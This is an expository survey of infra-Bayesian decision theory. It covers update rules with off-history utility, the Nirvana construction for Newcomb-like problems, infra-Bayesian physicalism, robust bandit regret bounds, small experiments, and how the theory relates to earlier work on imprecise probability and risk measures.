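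At the other extreme, setting g = 0 gives an event A inside Z the value v(A)/v(Z). This is known as the geometric rule in the literature on interval probabilities. It divides by the lowest probability of the observed event Z, while the rule with g = 1 divides by the highest.

### What the constant stores

The set form of the update shows why infra-Bayesian beliefs contain constants. It takes each a-measure (m, b) through three steps:

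- restrict m to Z,
- add to b the value that m gives g outside Z,
- subtract h(0⋆g) from the new constant and divide both mass and constant by h(1⋆g) − h(0⋆g).

In the three-colour urn with g = ½, the distribution with p = 0 has mass 1/3 on red and 2/3 on green. Restriction removes the green mass, but the agent would have received ½ there, so the constant becomes (2/3)·½ = 1/3. The distribution with p = 2/3 has no green mass and keeps the constant 0. The divisor is 2/3, which gives the a-measures

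- masses (½, 0) and constant ½,
- masses (½, 1) and constant 0,

with red first. The second has a total mass of 3/2. After the update, f has the value f(red)/2 + min(f(blue), ½).

No credal set ranks bets this way. A bet on blue is worth ½ at either the full stake or half of it. Under a credal set, halving the stake halves the value, so the two values could be equal only if both were 0. The updated belief is not C-additive either, because a sure payment of ½ is worth ¾. Updating a credal set can therefore produce a belief whose preferences are neither maxmin nor variational.

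Updating an infradistribution gives another infradistribution when the divisor is positive. The restricted masses are nonnegative, and the new constants are too, because h(0⋆g) is the lowest value of b plus the stored payoff over the whole set. The update preserves homogeneity if g = 0 and cohomogeneity if g = 1.

The result is an object of the same kind, so the agent can update again without consulting its original belief. Suppose it learns Y and then Z. The first update fills in g outside Y, and the second fills in g on the part of Y outside Z. Together they evaluate the function that equals f where both Y and Z hold and g elsewhere. The shifts and divisions combine into a single shift and division, so the result is the same as one update on "Y and Z". The agent still needs to know g for outcomes it has not yet ruled out.

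### Conditional penalties without stored payoffs

Earlier rules for beliefs with penalties also change the constant, but they don't use it to store payoffs. Pires's central axiom leads to one of these rules. If f is exactly as good as a constant payoff v after the event, then receiving f on the event and v outside it should be exactly as good as v beforehand. In symbols,

h(f⋆v) = v.

Pires proves that if every distribution gives the event positive probability, this axiom holds exactly when the agent updates each distribution separately. In the three-colour urn, the solutions are v = 1/3 for red and v = 0 for blue, as in the table. The payoff assumed outside the event differs between bets, so the resulting ranking can conflict with a plan that fixes one payoff there.

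If h is C-additive, we can subtract v from both sides to get h((f − v)⋆0) = 0. This is Walley's generalised Bayes rule. Pelessoni and Vicig, in *Uncertainty Modelling and Conditioning with Convex Imprecise Previsions*, extend it to beliefs with penalties and prove that v is unique if the observed event has a positive lower probability. When every distribution gives the event positive probability, solving the equation for v gives

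v = min over μ of μ(f | Z) + α(μ)/μ(Z).

Each distribution is updated by Bayes' rule, and its penalty is divided by the probability that it gave to Z.

For example, suppose the penalty in the three-colour urn falls linearly from 0.1 at p = 0 to zero at p = 2/3. After "not green", the distribution with p = 0 makes red certain, and its penalty becomes 0.1/(1/3) = 0.3. A bet on blue is then worth 0.3. In the infra-Bayesian update with a payoff of 0.3 on green, the constant at p = 0 becomes 0.1 + (2/3)·0.3 = 0.3 before it is divided by h(1⋆g) − h(0⋆g). The 0.1 reflects doubt about the distribution, and the remaining 0.2 comes from a payoff that the agent no longer receives. The two can't be separated once they are added, so the constant in an updated belief no longer measures confidence alone.

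In *Dynamic Variational Preferences* (2006), Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini achieve consistency another way, by requiring the penalties to obey the addition rule for staged beliefs, with a discount factor for later periods.

If a belief has this staged form, with "Z or not Z" as its first stage, then

h(f⋆g) = h₀(k(f), k′(g)),

where h₀ is the belief about the first stage, and k and k′ are the beliefs within and outside Z. Since h₀ is monotone, g can't reverse the ranking that k gives, although it can create ties. The agent can simply use k after the observation and forget g.

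The belief about the three-colour urn doesn't have this form. The smallest staged belief that contains it allows any probability of Z from 1/3 to 1 and any probability of blue given Z from 0 to 2/3. The probability of red could then be anything from 1/9 to 1, although the agent knows that it is 1/3. Maccheroni and colleagues restrict the prior belief so that conditional preferences don't depend on g, whereas Appel and Kosoy allow any prior belief but need an update that depends on g. As an operation on constants, Appel and Kosoy's update is a variant of the earlier penalty rules.

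### Reweighting a mixture of hypotheses

Suppose an agent gives the hypotheses h₁, h₂, … the prior probabilities ζ₁, ζ₂, … and averages their worst-case values. Appel and Kosoy's sixth theorem states that the agent can update each hypothesis separately and then average the results with weights proportional to ζᵢPᵢ, where

Pᵢ = hᵢ(1⋆g) − hᵢ(0⋆g).

When each hypothesis is a single distribution, Pᵢ is the probability of the observed event under hypothesis i, so this is Bayes' rule for hypotheses. In general, Pᵢ measures how much the agent's payoffs on Z can affect its worst-case value under hypothesis i.

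The proof follows from the definition of the update. The numerator is the average of hᵢ(f⋆g) − hᵢ(0⋆g), which by that definition equals Pᵢ·(hᵢ|g)(f), and the denominator is the average of the Pᵢ.

Suppose one hypothesis is the three-colour urn and the other gives each colour probability exactly 1/3, with a prior of ½ each. The agent learns that the ball is not green. With g = 0, the first hypothesis has P = 1/3, its lowest probability of "not green", and the second has P = 2/3, so their new weights are 1/3 and 2/3. With g = 1, the first has P = 1, its highest probability of "not green", and the second still has P = 2/3, so the new weights are 0.6 and 0.4. A bet on red is then worth 2/3 with g = 0 and 0.6·(1/3) + 0.4·(1/2) = 0.4 with g = 1.

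Total ignorance is an extreme example. If g is a constant c between 0 and 1, this hypothesis has P = min(1, c) − min(0, c) = c. With g = 0, P is 0, so any observation that rules something out removes the hypothesis from the mixture. With g = 1, P is 1, the highest possible value, because Murphy can make the observed event certain. The weights therefore depend on both the evidence and what is at stake, so they are not ordinary posterior probabilities.

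The theorem is a variant of Bayes' rule for mixtures, with concave functionals in place of distributions. The search found no earlier version with weights that depend on g. An order on acts isn't enough to state the theorem, because it doesn't determine Pᵢ.

### Updating a staged belief

The Infra-Disintegration Theorem covers an agent that is also unsure about the prior. Let h be a belief about x and K(x) the belief about y given x, so that their semidirect product is the joint belief. Appel and Kosoy show that the updated joint belief is also the semidirect product of a new belief h′ about x and a new belief K′(x) about y given x.

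The second stage is simple, since K′(x) is K(x) updated with the part of g that belongs to x. To find the first stage, define

β(x) = K(x)(0⋆g) and α(x) = K(x)(1⋆g) − K(x)(0⋆g).

By the definition of the update, K(x)(f⋆g) = α(x)·K′(x)(f) + β(x). Substituting this into the joint belief gives

h′(u) = [h(αu + β) − h(β)] / [h(α + β) − h(β)].

Here u(x) is the value that K′(x) gives. Multiplying it by α and adding β recovers the value before the second-stage update, which h can then evaluate.

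In the example with two urn hypotheses, suppose the prior probability of the three-colour urn can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and let g = 1. The three-colour urn has α = 1 and β = 0. The urn with equal chances has α = 2/3 and β = 1/3, because it guarantees an expected payoff of 1/3 from green. After the update, a bet on red is worth 1/3 under the three-colour urn and 1/2 under the other, so αu + β is 1/3 and 2/3 respectively. The worst prior gives the three-colour urn probability 0.6, so h(αu + β) is about 0.467 and h(β) is about 0.133. The bet is therefore worth (0.467 − 0.133)/(1 − 0.133), or about 0.385, compared with 0.4 under the even prior.

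If h is a single distribution, the β terms cancel in the numerator and the denominator, which gives the reweighting theorem again. With a set of priors they don't cancel, because changing the prior also changes the payoff the agent expects from the ruled-out outcomes.

The new second stage is not quite an infrakernel, because it is undefined where α(x) = 0 and its Lipschitz constants may grow without limit as α(x) approaches 0. The joint belief is still an infradistribution, because h′ gives little weight to such x. The theorem applies only if the joint belief was a semidirect product before the update.

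For ordinary distributions, the theorem is Bayes' rule applied to a joint distribution. Epstein and Schneider's rectangular credal sets also keep their form when updated, but their rule updates each distribution separately and uses no off-history utility. The search found no earlier theorem that preserves the staged form under an update that depends on g, so the verdict is "no counterpart found". The proof is only a substitution, so an equivalent calculation could well appear as an unnamed step in work on recursive preferences.

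## Policy-dependent environments and learning: what appears new

Kosoy sees the theory's main novelty outside its update rule, because that rule ranks bets the same way an older one does. In a second AXRP interview, Filan's *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, she names two contributions besides the update's new mathematical form. One combines imprecise probability with reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from the rewards their actions bring. The other applies the theory to problems in which someone predicts the agent's choice. Elsewhere she also names infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of agents that are part of the physical world.

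### Beliefs that depend on the policy

A policy specifies an action for every possible history of actions and observations. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment gives a probability distribution over observations after each action. This distribution can depend on what the agent has done, but not on what it would do in other situations. This rules out an environment that contains a good predictor of the agent. Such an environment is also outside the agent's hypotheses because, as Kosoy told Filan, an agent can't simulate a predictor that is simulating the agent.

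Appel and Kosoy therefore describe a hypothesis by a belief function Θ, which assigns to every policy π an infradistribution Θ(π) over histories. The agent chooses the policy with the highest value Θ(π)(f). Later infra-Bayesian texts call one class of these belief functions "causal laws". They are unrelated to the belief functions of Dempster and Shafer. Policies are deterministic, but an agent can still randomise by consulting a random number generator. The generator's output counts as an observation, so Murphy may be able to bias it.

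Belief functions come in three forms, which differ in what Murphy chooses:

- In the causal form, Murphy chooses an environment, which then responds to the agent's actions.
- In the pseudocausal form, Murphy chooses a distribution over histories, and any history that contradicts π counts as the best possible payoff.
- In the acausal form, Murphy chooses a distribution over pairs of a policy and a history, and any pair whose policy is not π counts as the best possible payoff.

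If payoffs lie in [0, 1] and Z is the set of histories consistent with π, the pseudocausal value is

Θ(π)(f) = h(f⋆1).

This is the first term of the update on Z with off-history utility 1, which Gilboa and Schmeidler call the pessimistic rule. The agent must leave out the subtraction and division that complete the update, because the amounts subtracted and divided by differ between policies. For example, normalisation would lower a policy with h(f⋆1) = 0.6 and h(0⋆1) = 0.5 from 0.6 to 0.2, putting it below a policy with the values 0.5 and 0, which would stay at 0.5.

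Outside infra-Bayesianism, Fengqiao Luo and Sanjay Mehrotra studied robust optimisation problems in which the set of possible distributions depends on the decision. A belief function is a variant of this idea in which the decisions are policies and infradistributions replace the sets of distributions. The search found no earlier counterpart to the three forms or to Appel's theorems on translating between them.

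### Nirvana and Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it expects the agent to one-box. Suppose the predictor never errs.

If Murphy could freely choose the contents of the opaque box, the worst case would be $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent would take both boxes. This calculation leaves out the predictor's accuracy, because it lets Murphy fill the box for an agent who takes both and empty it for an agent who takes one.

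Appel and Kosoy correct this with an imaginary outcome called Nirvana, which is worth at least as much as any real payoff. A hypothesis that mispredicts the agent's policy sends the agent to Nirvana.

| Policy | Predictor expects one-boxing | Predictor expects two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-boxing | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| two-boxing | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

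Murphy never chooses a wrong prediction, so the agent one-boxes, even though the boxes are already filled in each column's environment. The construction also works if the predictor is right only 99 per cent of the time. Murphy then chooses which policy the predictor tries to match, and the box's contents do not match it 1 per cent of the time. One-boxing is worth $990,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + 0.01·$1,000,000 = $11,000.

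The same device turns pseudocausal beliefs into causal ones. Each history becomes an environment that shows the history's observations as long as the agent's actions match it, and sends the agent to Nirvana at the first mismatch.

Kosoy describes the resulting behaviour as more or less equivalent to functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone computes it. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, from 2009, had already ranked whole policies in a similar way, so the recommendation to one-box is not new. Filling in the best payoff is not a new calculation either, since the pessimistic rule does the same for bets. But the search found no earlier work that applies this rule to the event that the agent follows a given policy, and so represents a predictor by a worst case over environments that don't depend on the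 policy.

### The fairness condition

If Nirvana has a finite value, Murphy may accept a small chance of it in exchange for a large loss to the agent elsewhere. Counterfactual mugging, another standard problem, shows when this happens. A predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $100. After tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it expects the agent would have paid after heads.

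Let Nirvana be worth $10,000, the same as the best real payoff. If the agent's policy is to pay and the predictor expects this, the policy is worth ½·(−$100) + ½·$10,000 = $4,950. If the predictor wrongly expects a refusal, the agent gets nothing after tails, but after heads its payment contradicts the prediction and leads to Nirvana, for an average of $5,000. Murphy therefore chooses the correct prediction, which is worse for the agent by $50. A policy of refusing is worth $0, so the agent pays.

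Suppose the coin lands heads only 1 per cent of the time. The policy of paying is worth $9,899 with a correct prediction, but 0.01·$10,000 = $100 with a wrong one, because the agent rarely gets the chance to contradict the prediction. Murphy chooses the wrong prediction, so the translation gives paying a value of $100 instead of $9,899. Nirvana would have to be worth at least $989,900 to prevent this.

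Appel proved that a belief function has a causal translation with nearly the same values if it satisfies a fairness condition. The condition requires that if what happens now depends on what the agent would do in another situation, the size of this effect is at most proportional to the discounted probability of reaching that situation. Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging with a fair coin meet the condition. Counterfactual mugging with the biased coin meets it only with a larger constant of proportionality, which in the example corresponds to a more valuable Nirvana.

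Parfit's hitchhiker can require an arbitrarily large constant. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and offers rescue only if the traveller seems likely to pay after reaching town. Let rescue with payment be worth 0.9, rescue without payment 1, and being left behind 0. Suppose the driver misjudges the traveller 1 per cent of the time.

With a correct prediction, a policy of paying is worth 0.99·0.9 = 0.891. If the driver is instead trying to match a policy of refusing, the traveller reaches town only 1 per cent of the time, and payment can contradict the prediction only there. With Nirvana worth 1, Murphy can therefore reduce the value of paying to 0.01, the same as refusing. Nirvana would have to be worth at least 89.1 to restore the original value. The required value rises with the driver's accuracy, and if the driver never errs, no value is enough, because a traveller left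 in the desert never has a chance to act against the prediction.

The acausal form handles this case because each of its outcomes includes the policy. The pair "refuses in town, left in the desert" contradicts a policy of paying even though the traveller never reaches town. However, Appel could translate acausal beliefs into pseudocausal ones only approximately. The search found no earlier counterpart to the fairness theorem, so it is one of the clearer candidates for a new theorem in this part of the theory.

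### Agents inside the physical world

In the usual models, the agent and its environment are separate, and each hypothesis must predict what the agent's sensors will show. The laws of physics can't do this without bridge rules, which translate physical states into observations and are far more complex than the laws themselves. Kosoy gave Filan the example of a towel thrown over an AI system's camera. If we describe the world through the camera, the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black is only slightly longer than the correct one, although no physicist would take it seriously. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is meant to let hypotheses describe the world from outside the agent's viewpoint. The agent knows its own source code, looks for places where the world runs that code, and compares the inputs the code receives there with its own observations.

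Kosoy and Appel start from a joint belief about physical states and the outputs of computer programs. An operation called the bridge transform extends it to a belief about which programs the physical world runs. Roughly, the world runs a program if a different output would have required a different physical state. The theory mainly uses cohomogeneous beliefs, a shifted form of a known class. The theory also restricts the agent's preferences, which can't count the running of a program as bad in itself. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had earlier tried to remove the boundary between agent and environment in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, but the search found no counterpart to the bridge transform.

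### Planning when the sets are known

A Markov decision process is a standard model of sequential choice. In each state the agent chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on that state and action. In a robust Markov decision process, nature chooses the transition distribution from a set P(s, a) for each state s and action a.

Garud Iyengar, and Arnab Nilim with Laurent El Ghaoui, published the basic theory in 2005. If nature chooses separately for each state and action, the best guaranteed value V satisfies

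V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ · min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′)],

where r is the reward, γ < 1 discounts later rewards and the sum runs over the next states s′. The agent can find V by applying the right-hand side repeatedly, since each application shrinks the largest error by a factor of at least 1/γ.

The inner minimum is the value that a crisp infrakernel assigns to the next state, and repeating it over time is backward evaluation of a staged belief. Planning in an infra-Bayesian decision process with known credal sets therefore restates robust dynamic programming. Aryal and colleagues point out that in robust decision processes, the set of possible environments usually does not depend on the policy. Belief functions allow this set to depend on the policy.

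### Learning which set is correct

Learning is harder because the agent doesn't know the sets. Most research on learning in robust decision processes assumes that each set is a ball around a centre of a known kind, such as a simulator's prediction, and that the agent can train in that simulator. Infra-Bayesian learning theory instead assumes that the agent learns from the world where nature makes its choices.

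One basic theorem carries over from Bayesian reinforcement learning, with guaranteed values in place of expected values. Suppose some family of policies learns every hypothesis in a countable class, meaning that its regret under each hypothesis tends to 0 as the agent gives more weight to the future. Regret is the gap between the best value that any policy can guarantee under a hypothesis and the value that the chosen policy guarantees. Then the policies that are optimal for any prior that gives each hypothesis positive probability also learn the class. Their average regret under the prior can't exceed that of the learning family, and regret is never negative, so their regret under a hypothesis with prior probability ζ is at most 1/ζ times their average regret.

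Kosoy's 2024 thesis gives rates for multi-armed bandits, in which the agent chooses one of several actions, called arms, in every round. Each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. Nature picks the true hypothesis before the first round. In every round it then picks any distribution from the chosen arm's set, and the agent sees an outcome drawn from that distribution. After T rounds, the regret is

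T·V* − expected total reward,

where V* is the highest worst-case reward that any arm offers under the true hypothesis. If this hypothesis guarantees 0.7 but the arm pays 0.8 every time, the regret is −0.1 per round.

Kosoy gives the example of a city that sets the durations of its traffic lights every day. One road has a fixed but unknown expected number of trips. The expected total of trips to the beach and the cinema is fixed, but the split between them can vary in any way, for example because of the weather or the lights themselves. A stochastic bandit does not fit this problem, because the traffic has no fixed distribution for each setting. Standard adversarial bandits with infinitely many arms do not fit either, because they need the reward to depend on the settings in a regular way, and here it does not.

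The main theorem assumes that every credal set consists of the distributions whose mean outcome satisfies certain linear equations. Let W be the number of independent equations and Z the dimension of the space that describes the hypotheses. The reward must also be a convex function of the outcome and must not change too fast. Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data and selects the one with the highest guaranteed reward. It plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome substantially narrows the set, and then selects again. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret grows at most as

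(R/σ) · Z² · W^(5/6) · √T.

Here R measures the scale of the hypotheses, and σ is the sine of an angle between the solutions of the equations and the boundary of the set of possible mean outcomes. If σ is close to 0, the solutions are nearly parallel to the boundary, and a small error in the equations can greatly change the credal set.

Kosoy's setting includes stochastic linear bandits and zero-sum games with an unknown payoff matrix as special cases. The algorithm extends the known optimistic selection rule for stochastic linear bandits. For the zero-sum games, adversarial bandit algorithms already achieved regret of order √T that does not depend on the number of the opponent's strategies. Kosoy adds a bound that grows only logarithmically in T when a positive gap separates the hypotheses in a suitable sense. The search found no earlier regret bound for general linear classes of unknown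 credal sets.

### A general measure of difficulty

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the decision-estimation coefficient, which *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) had used for ordinary models. Suppose the agent has an estimate of what each action produces and draws its next action from a distribution p. Some models predict almost the same outcomes as the estimate for the actions that p selects, so the next observation will hardly distinguish them from the estimate. The coefficient is the lowest regret that any choice of p can guarantee against all these models. If it is small, the agent either does well or learns something in each round.

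In the robust version, Appel and Kosoy replace the distance between two predictions by a one-sided distance between sets,

D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν).

This distance is 0 whenever Ψ lies inside Φ. For example, the urn's interval from 0.3 to 0.45 has distance 0 to the interval from 0.2 to 0.5, because the wider interval contains the narrower one. The distance from the wider interval to the narrower one is positive, because the narrower one excludes a probability of 0.2.

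Their algorithm also needs an estimate that becomes accurate over time, and it computes this with an imaginary prediction market. The market has one bettor for every hypothesis. A bettor with a true hypothesis makes money whenever the market odds conflict with it, but the bettors' total wealth stays constant, so such conflicts can't continue for long. But the odds can agree with a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. If a hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 and the arm's reward is always 0.8, a repeated forecast of 0.9 doesn't contradict the hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits when the odds overestimate the reward. This bettor is unnecessary with ordinary models, because a forecast that agrees with a true ordinary model can't be too optimistic.

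The upper and lower bounds on regret don't match. For example, if the coefficient shrinks like the square root of the distance ε, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4), apart from the estimation term, and the lower bound grows as T^(1/2). The bounds are still enough to determine whether any algorithm can achieve regret of order T^q with q < 1, provided that a sufficiently accurate estimator exists. The robust coefficient, a variant of the earlier one, improves the bound for linear robust bandits by reducing the factor Z² to Z.

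It also improves the rate for robust decision processes. Yi Tian and co-authors studied zero-sum games in 2020, and Kosoy reads their result as a regret bound for infra-Bayesian decision processes, because the opponent's hidden moves play the same role as Murphy's choices. Tian and co-authors also showed that the agent should compare itself with the guaranteed value, because its regret can grow exponentially with the length of an episode if it competes with the best policy in hindsight.

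Let the process have S states and A actions, and let the agent play T episodes of L steps each. Up to logarithmic factors, the two bounds are

- L² · (SA)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) for Tian and co-authors,
- L · √(S³AT) for Appel and Kosoy.

One factor of L in the first bound comes from a different scale for the rewards. If we remove that factor and ignore constants and logarithms, the second bound is lower once T exceeds S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes with 10 states and 4 actions. The improvement is therefore mainly in the bound's long-run growth. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm also isn't computationally efficient. The reading of Tian's result already gave learnability in this setting, but the search found no earlier bound of order √T for an agent that can't see the opponent's moves, so this rate appears to be a new theorem.

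### Learning in polynomial time

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave the first efficient algorithm for a class of these problems. They take the arms and outcomes to be points in Euclidean balls and the reward to be linear. An unknown system of linear equations links each arm to the mean outcomes that nature may choose, and the solution set must not be close to tangent to the ball of outcomes. The algorithm runs in polynomial time with regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because stochastic linear bandits are a special case. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for them unless P = NP.

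The first and simpler algorithm has regret of order T^(2/3) and shows what the agent has to learn. It plays each chosen arm for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes, which reduces the noise to about 1/√n. It uses an ellipsoid to record the combinations of arms and mean outcomes seen so far, and enlarges the ellipsoid only when a new average falls outside it. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so there are only about log n of them. The total regret is of order n + T/√n, and setting n = T^(2/3) makes both terms equal to T^(2/3).

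The algorithm may never discover the true equations. If nature only ever produces outcomes from a smaller set than the equations allow, the agent can't distinguish that set from the true one. This doesn't harm the agent, because outcomes that nature never produces can't reduce its reward.

Competing with an agent that knows only a partial description of the truth also appears in supervised learning. Kosoy and Pathak describe a framework by Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David in which each hypothesis gives a set of permitted labels, and the learner competes with someone who knows the correct set but not the label. Robust bandits are a variant of this framework in which the learner also chooses actions. The search found no earlier version of the polynomial-time theorem itself.

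These learning theorems use only credal sets and need no off-history utility, so the strongest new theorems belong to the part of the theory closest to Walley's. Kosoy has written that she isn't sure the general update rule was necessary for guarantees of this kind, and that good learning algorithms seem more important in practice.

### Experiments with small agents

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues reported the first experiments with an infra-Bayesian learning agent. The agent handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. As a check, they gave it a single a-measure with the same hypotheses as a Bayesian agent. In four two-armed bandits, both agents behaved identically.

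In a second experiment, the reward probabilities could change in every round, but stayed between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees a reward probability of at least 0.4. Its expected regret against the better arm is at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per round, while an agent that always chooses the first arm can have an expected regret of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain that the probabilities were at one particular corner of the allowed region. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

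In the simulation of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held either $10 or nothing. With a predictor of accuracy α, a higher probability of one-boxing raises the expected reward exactly when 10(2α − 1) > 1, or α > 0.55. The simulated agent switched from two-boxing to one-boxing at this threshold. But it knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so there was nothing to learn and no set of distributions to minimise over. Any agent that ranks policies by the same formula would make the same choice, with or without infra-Bayesian beliefs.

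The last experiment tests learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the better arm also has a small chance of giving −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to whether the world is risky and considers the worst case, while the Bayesian agents start with a prior of 99 or 1 per cent. The table shows the results for agents that always choose the arm with the highest current value.

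| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its current beliefs, hardly helped when the prior was wrong. It still had a catastrophe rate of 0.645 and a median regret of 595.2.

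The regrets fit a run of 100 rounds and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each time the agent pulls the trapped arm. That arm then has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, 9.6 below the other arm's. In a safe world it is the better arm, and the agent loses 0.4 in expected reward each round it avoids it, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore protects itself by avoiding this arm almost all the time, even in worlds where the arm is harmless.

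The comparison depends on the Bayesian prior. With the same numbers, a Bayesian agent that knows which arm pays more often, and considers only the next round, avoids that arm if the probability q of a risky world satisfies 9.6q > 0.4(1 − q), or q > 0.04. A prior of 5 per cent would therefore be enough to make it cautious. The experiment shows that worst-case evaluation protects an agent from a prior that is far too optimistic, but it compares the agent only with Bayesian baselines. The closest competitors for an agent that maximises guaranteed reward would be robust planners and adversarial bandit algorithms, and the experiment includes neither. Aryal and colleagues also note that their agent's regret still grows linearly with time, so the experiments don't yet test the theorems' √T rates.

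## What working apart from the literature cost and gained

Appel and Kosoy started from a problem in AI alignment and worked out much of their theory before they learned that other fields had studied sets of distributions. Appel says the 2020 posts took five months of work. He had planned a short summary of Kosoy's older posts on incomplete models, but the mathematics in them did not work. Kosoy then found a more general construction that contained the old ideas as special cases. Appel credits her with almost all of the ideas and theorems, and himself with writing them up and filling in the proofs.

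### What they said about originality

In a short paragraph on earlier work in the first technical post, from August 2020, Appel and Kosoy guess that someone in convex analysis had already proved their first three theorems. They also write that sets of distributions were known as "imprecise probability", and that Shige Peng had written a book on nonlinear expectations, which extends parts of probability theory to functionals like h. They found this work only after reaching the ideas independently. They claim as new the extra data that make a dynamically consistent update possible and the treatment of environments, which links the theory to reinforcement learning.

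By the time they wrote a second long post later that year, they knew Walley's book. They took the best-case counterpart of a crisp belief, −h(−f), from it and recommended it to readers as a source for most facts about crisp beliefs. They added that earlier work on imprecise probability did not seem to have gone beyond crisp beliefs, and that a dynamically consistent update required doing so.

### Beliefs beyond credal sets before 2020

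The historical half of this claim is wrong by 17 years. Pelessoni and Vicig presented convex previsions, which attach a penalty to each distribution, at a 2003 conference on imprecise probability. One of their remarks contains the set form of such a belief. They take all pairs (Q, r) of a linear prevision Q and a number r for which Q(X) + r is at least the stated price P(X) for every X. The prevision P is convex exactly when P(X) is the infimum of Q(X) + r over these pairs, and centered if the infimum of r is also 0. With m = Q and b = r, these pairs are a-measures of total mass 1, and the condition on r is the normalisation h(0) = 0. Convex risk measures had appeared in finance in 2002, and variational preferences followed in economics in 2006.

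The mathematical half of the claim is harder to judge. Gilboa and Schmeidler had a dynamically consistent update in 1993, but they described its result only as a ranking. Epstein and Schneider achieved consistency with ordinary credal sets in 2003 by admitting only rectangular ones. If the agent may start from any credal set and wants numerical values after updating, it needs something more general than credal sets. How much more general depends on the observation, as Diffractor's motivating example shows.

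In this example, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in. In COPY, it receives 1 for naming the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it receives 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it receives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Saying "tails" after tails helps in COPY and doesn't change the reward in REVERSE HEADS, so the agent plans to do that. The expected rewards then depend on its answer after heads.

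| Answer after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent therefore plans to say "tails" in both cases. If it sees heads and updates each environment separately, both answers have a worst case of 0, and it no longer has a reason to keep to its plan. To keep preferring "tails", it must remember that the tails branch contributed 0.5 to its expected reward in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. After normalisation, these contributions become constants of 0.5 for COPY and 0 for REVERSE HEADS, so "tails" has a worst case of 0.5 and "heads" has a worst case of 0.

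Both environments give heads the same probability, so both still have total mass 1 after the update. The updated belief is thus an ordinary penalised worst case, of the kind that Pelessoni and Vicig had described. Other masses appear when the hypotheses disagree about how likely the observation was. If the agent starts from a credal set and observes an event Z, a distribution μ has the total mass

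μ(Z) / [h(1⋆g) − h(0⋆g)]

after the update, where g is again the off-history utility. With g = 1 the divisor is the highest probability of Z, and with g = 0 it is the lowest.

| Update of a credal set | Total masses afterwards | Earlier class that contains the result |
|---|---|---|
| all distributions give Z the same probability | 1 | convex risk measures (2002), convex previsions (2003) |
| g = 1 | at most 1 | cash-subadditive risk measures (2009) |
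| g = 0 | at least 1 | Ruszczyński and Shapiro's convex risk functions (2006) |
| g = ½ in the three-colour urn | from ½ to 3/2 | Ruszczyński and Shapiro's convex risk functions (2006) |

Finance had dropped cash additivity by 2009, when El Karoui and Ravanelli introduced cash-subadditive measures, and this counters part of the claim to generality. Their class contains every update with g = 1, the kind on which infra-Bayesian treatments of predictors are based. It doesn't contain the three-colour urn update with g = ½, under which a sure payment of ½ is worth ¾, because under cash subadditivity a sure payment is never worth more than its face value. Ruszczyński and Shapiro's 2006 framework is a stronger objection to the claim, since cash additivity is optional there and any total mass is allowed.

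Infradistributions were not a new class of functionals in 2020, but earlier researchers had used the extra numbers for other purposes, such as uncertain discounting.

### The price of the separation

The clearest drawback is repeated proof. The second long post of 2020 has eight separate pages of proofs and at least fifty numbered propositions, many of them about operations that specialists in risk measures or imprecise probability already used. Appel and Kosoy proved their duality theorem for compact spaces, then had to prove it again because they had changed the payoff functions, the upper completion and the class of spaces. The second proof contained the error about the topology on bounded continuous functions. The correct one is the strict topology, which analysts have known since R. Creighton Buck introduced it in 1958, though Appel described it as unusual and obscure.

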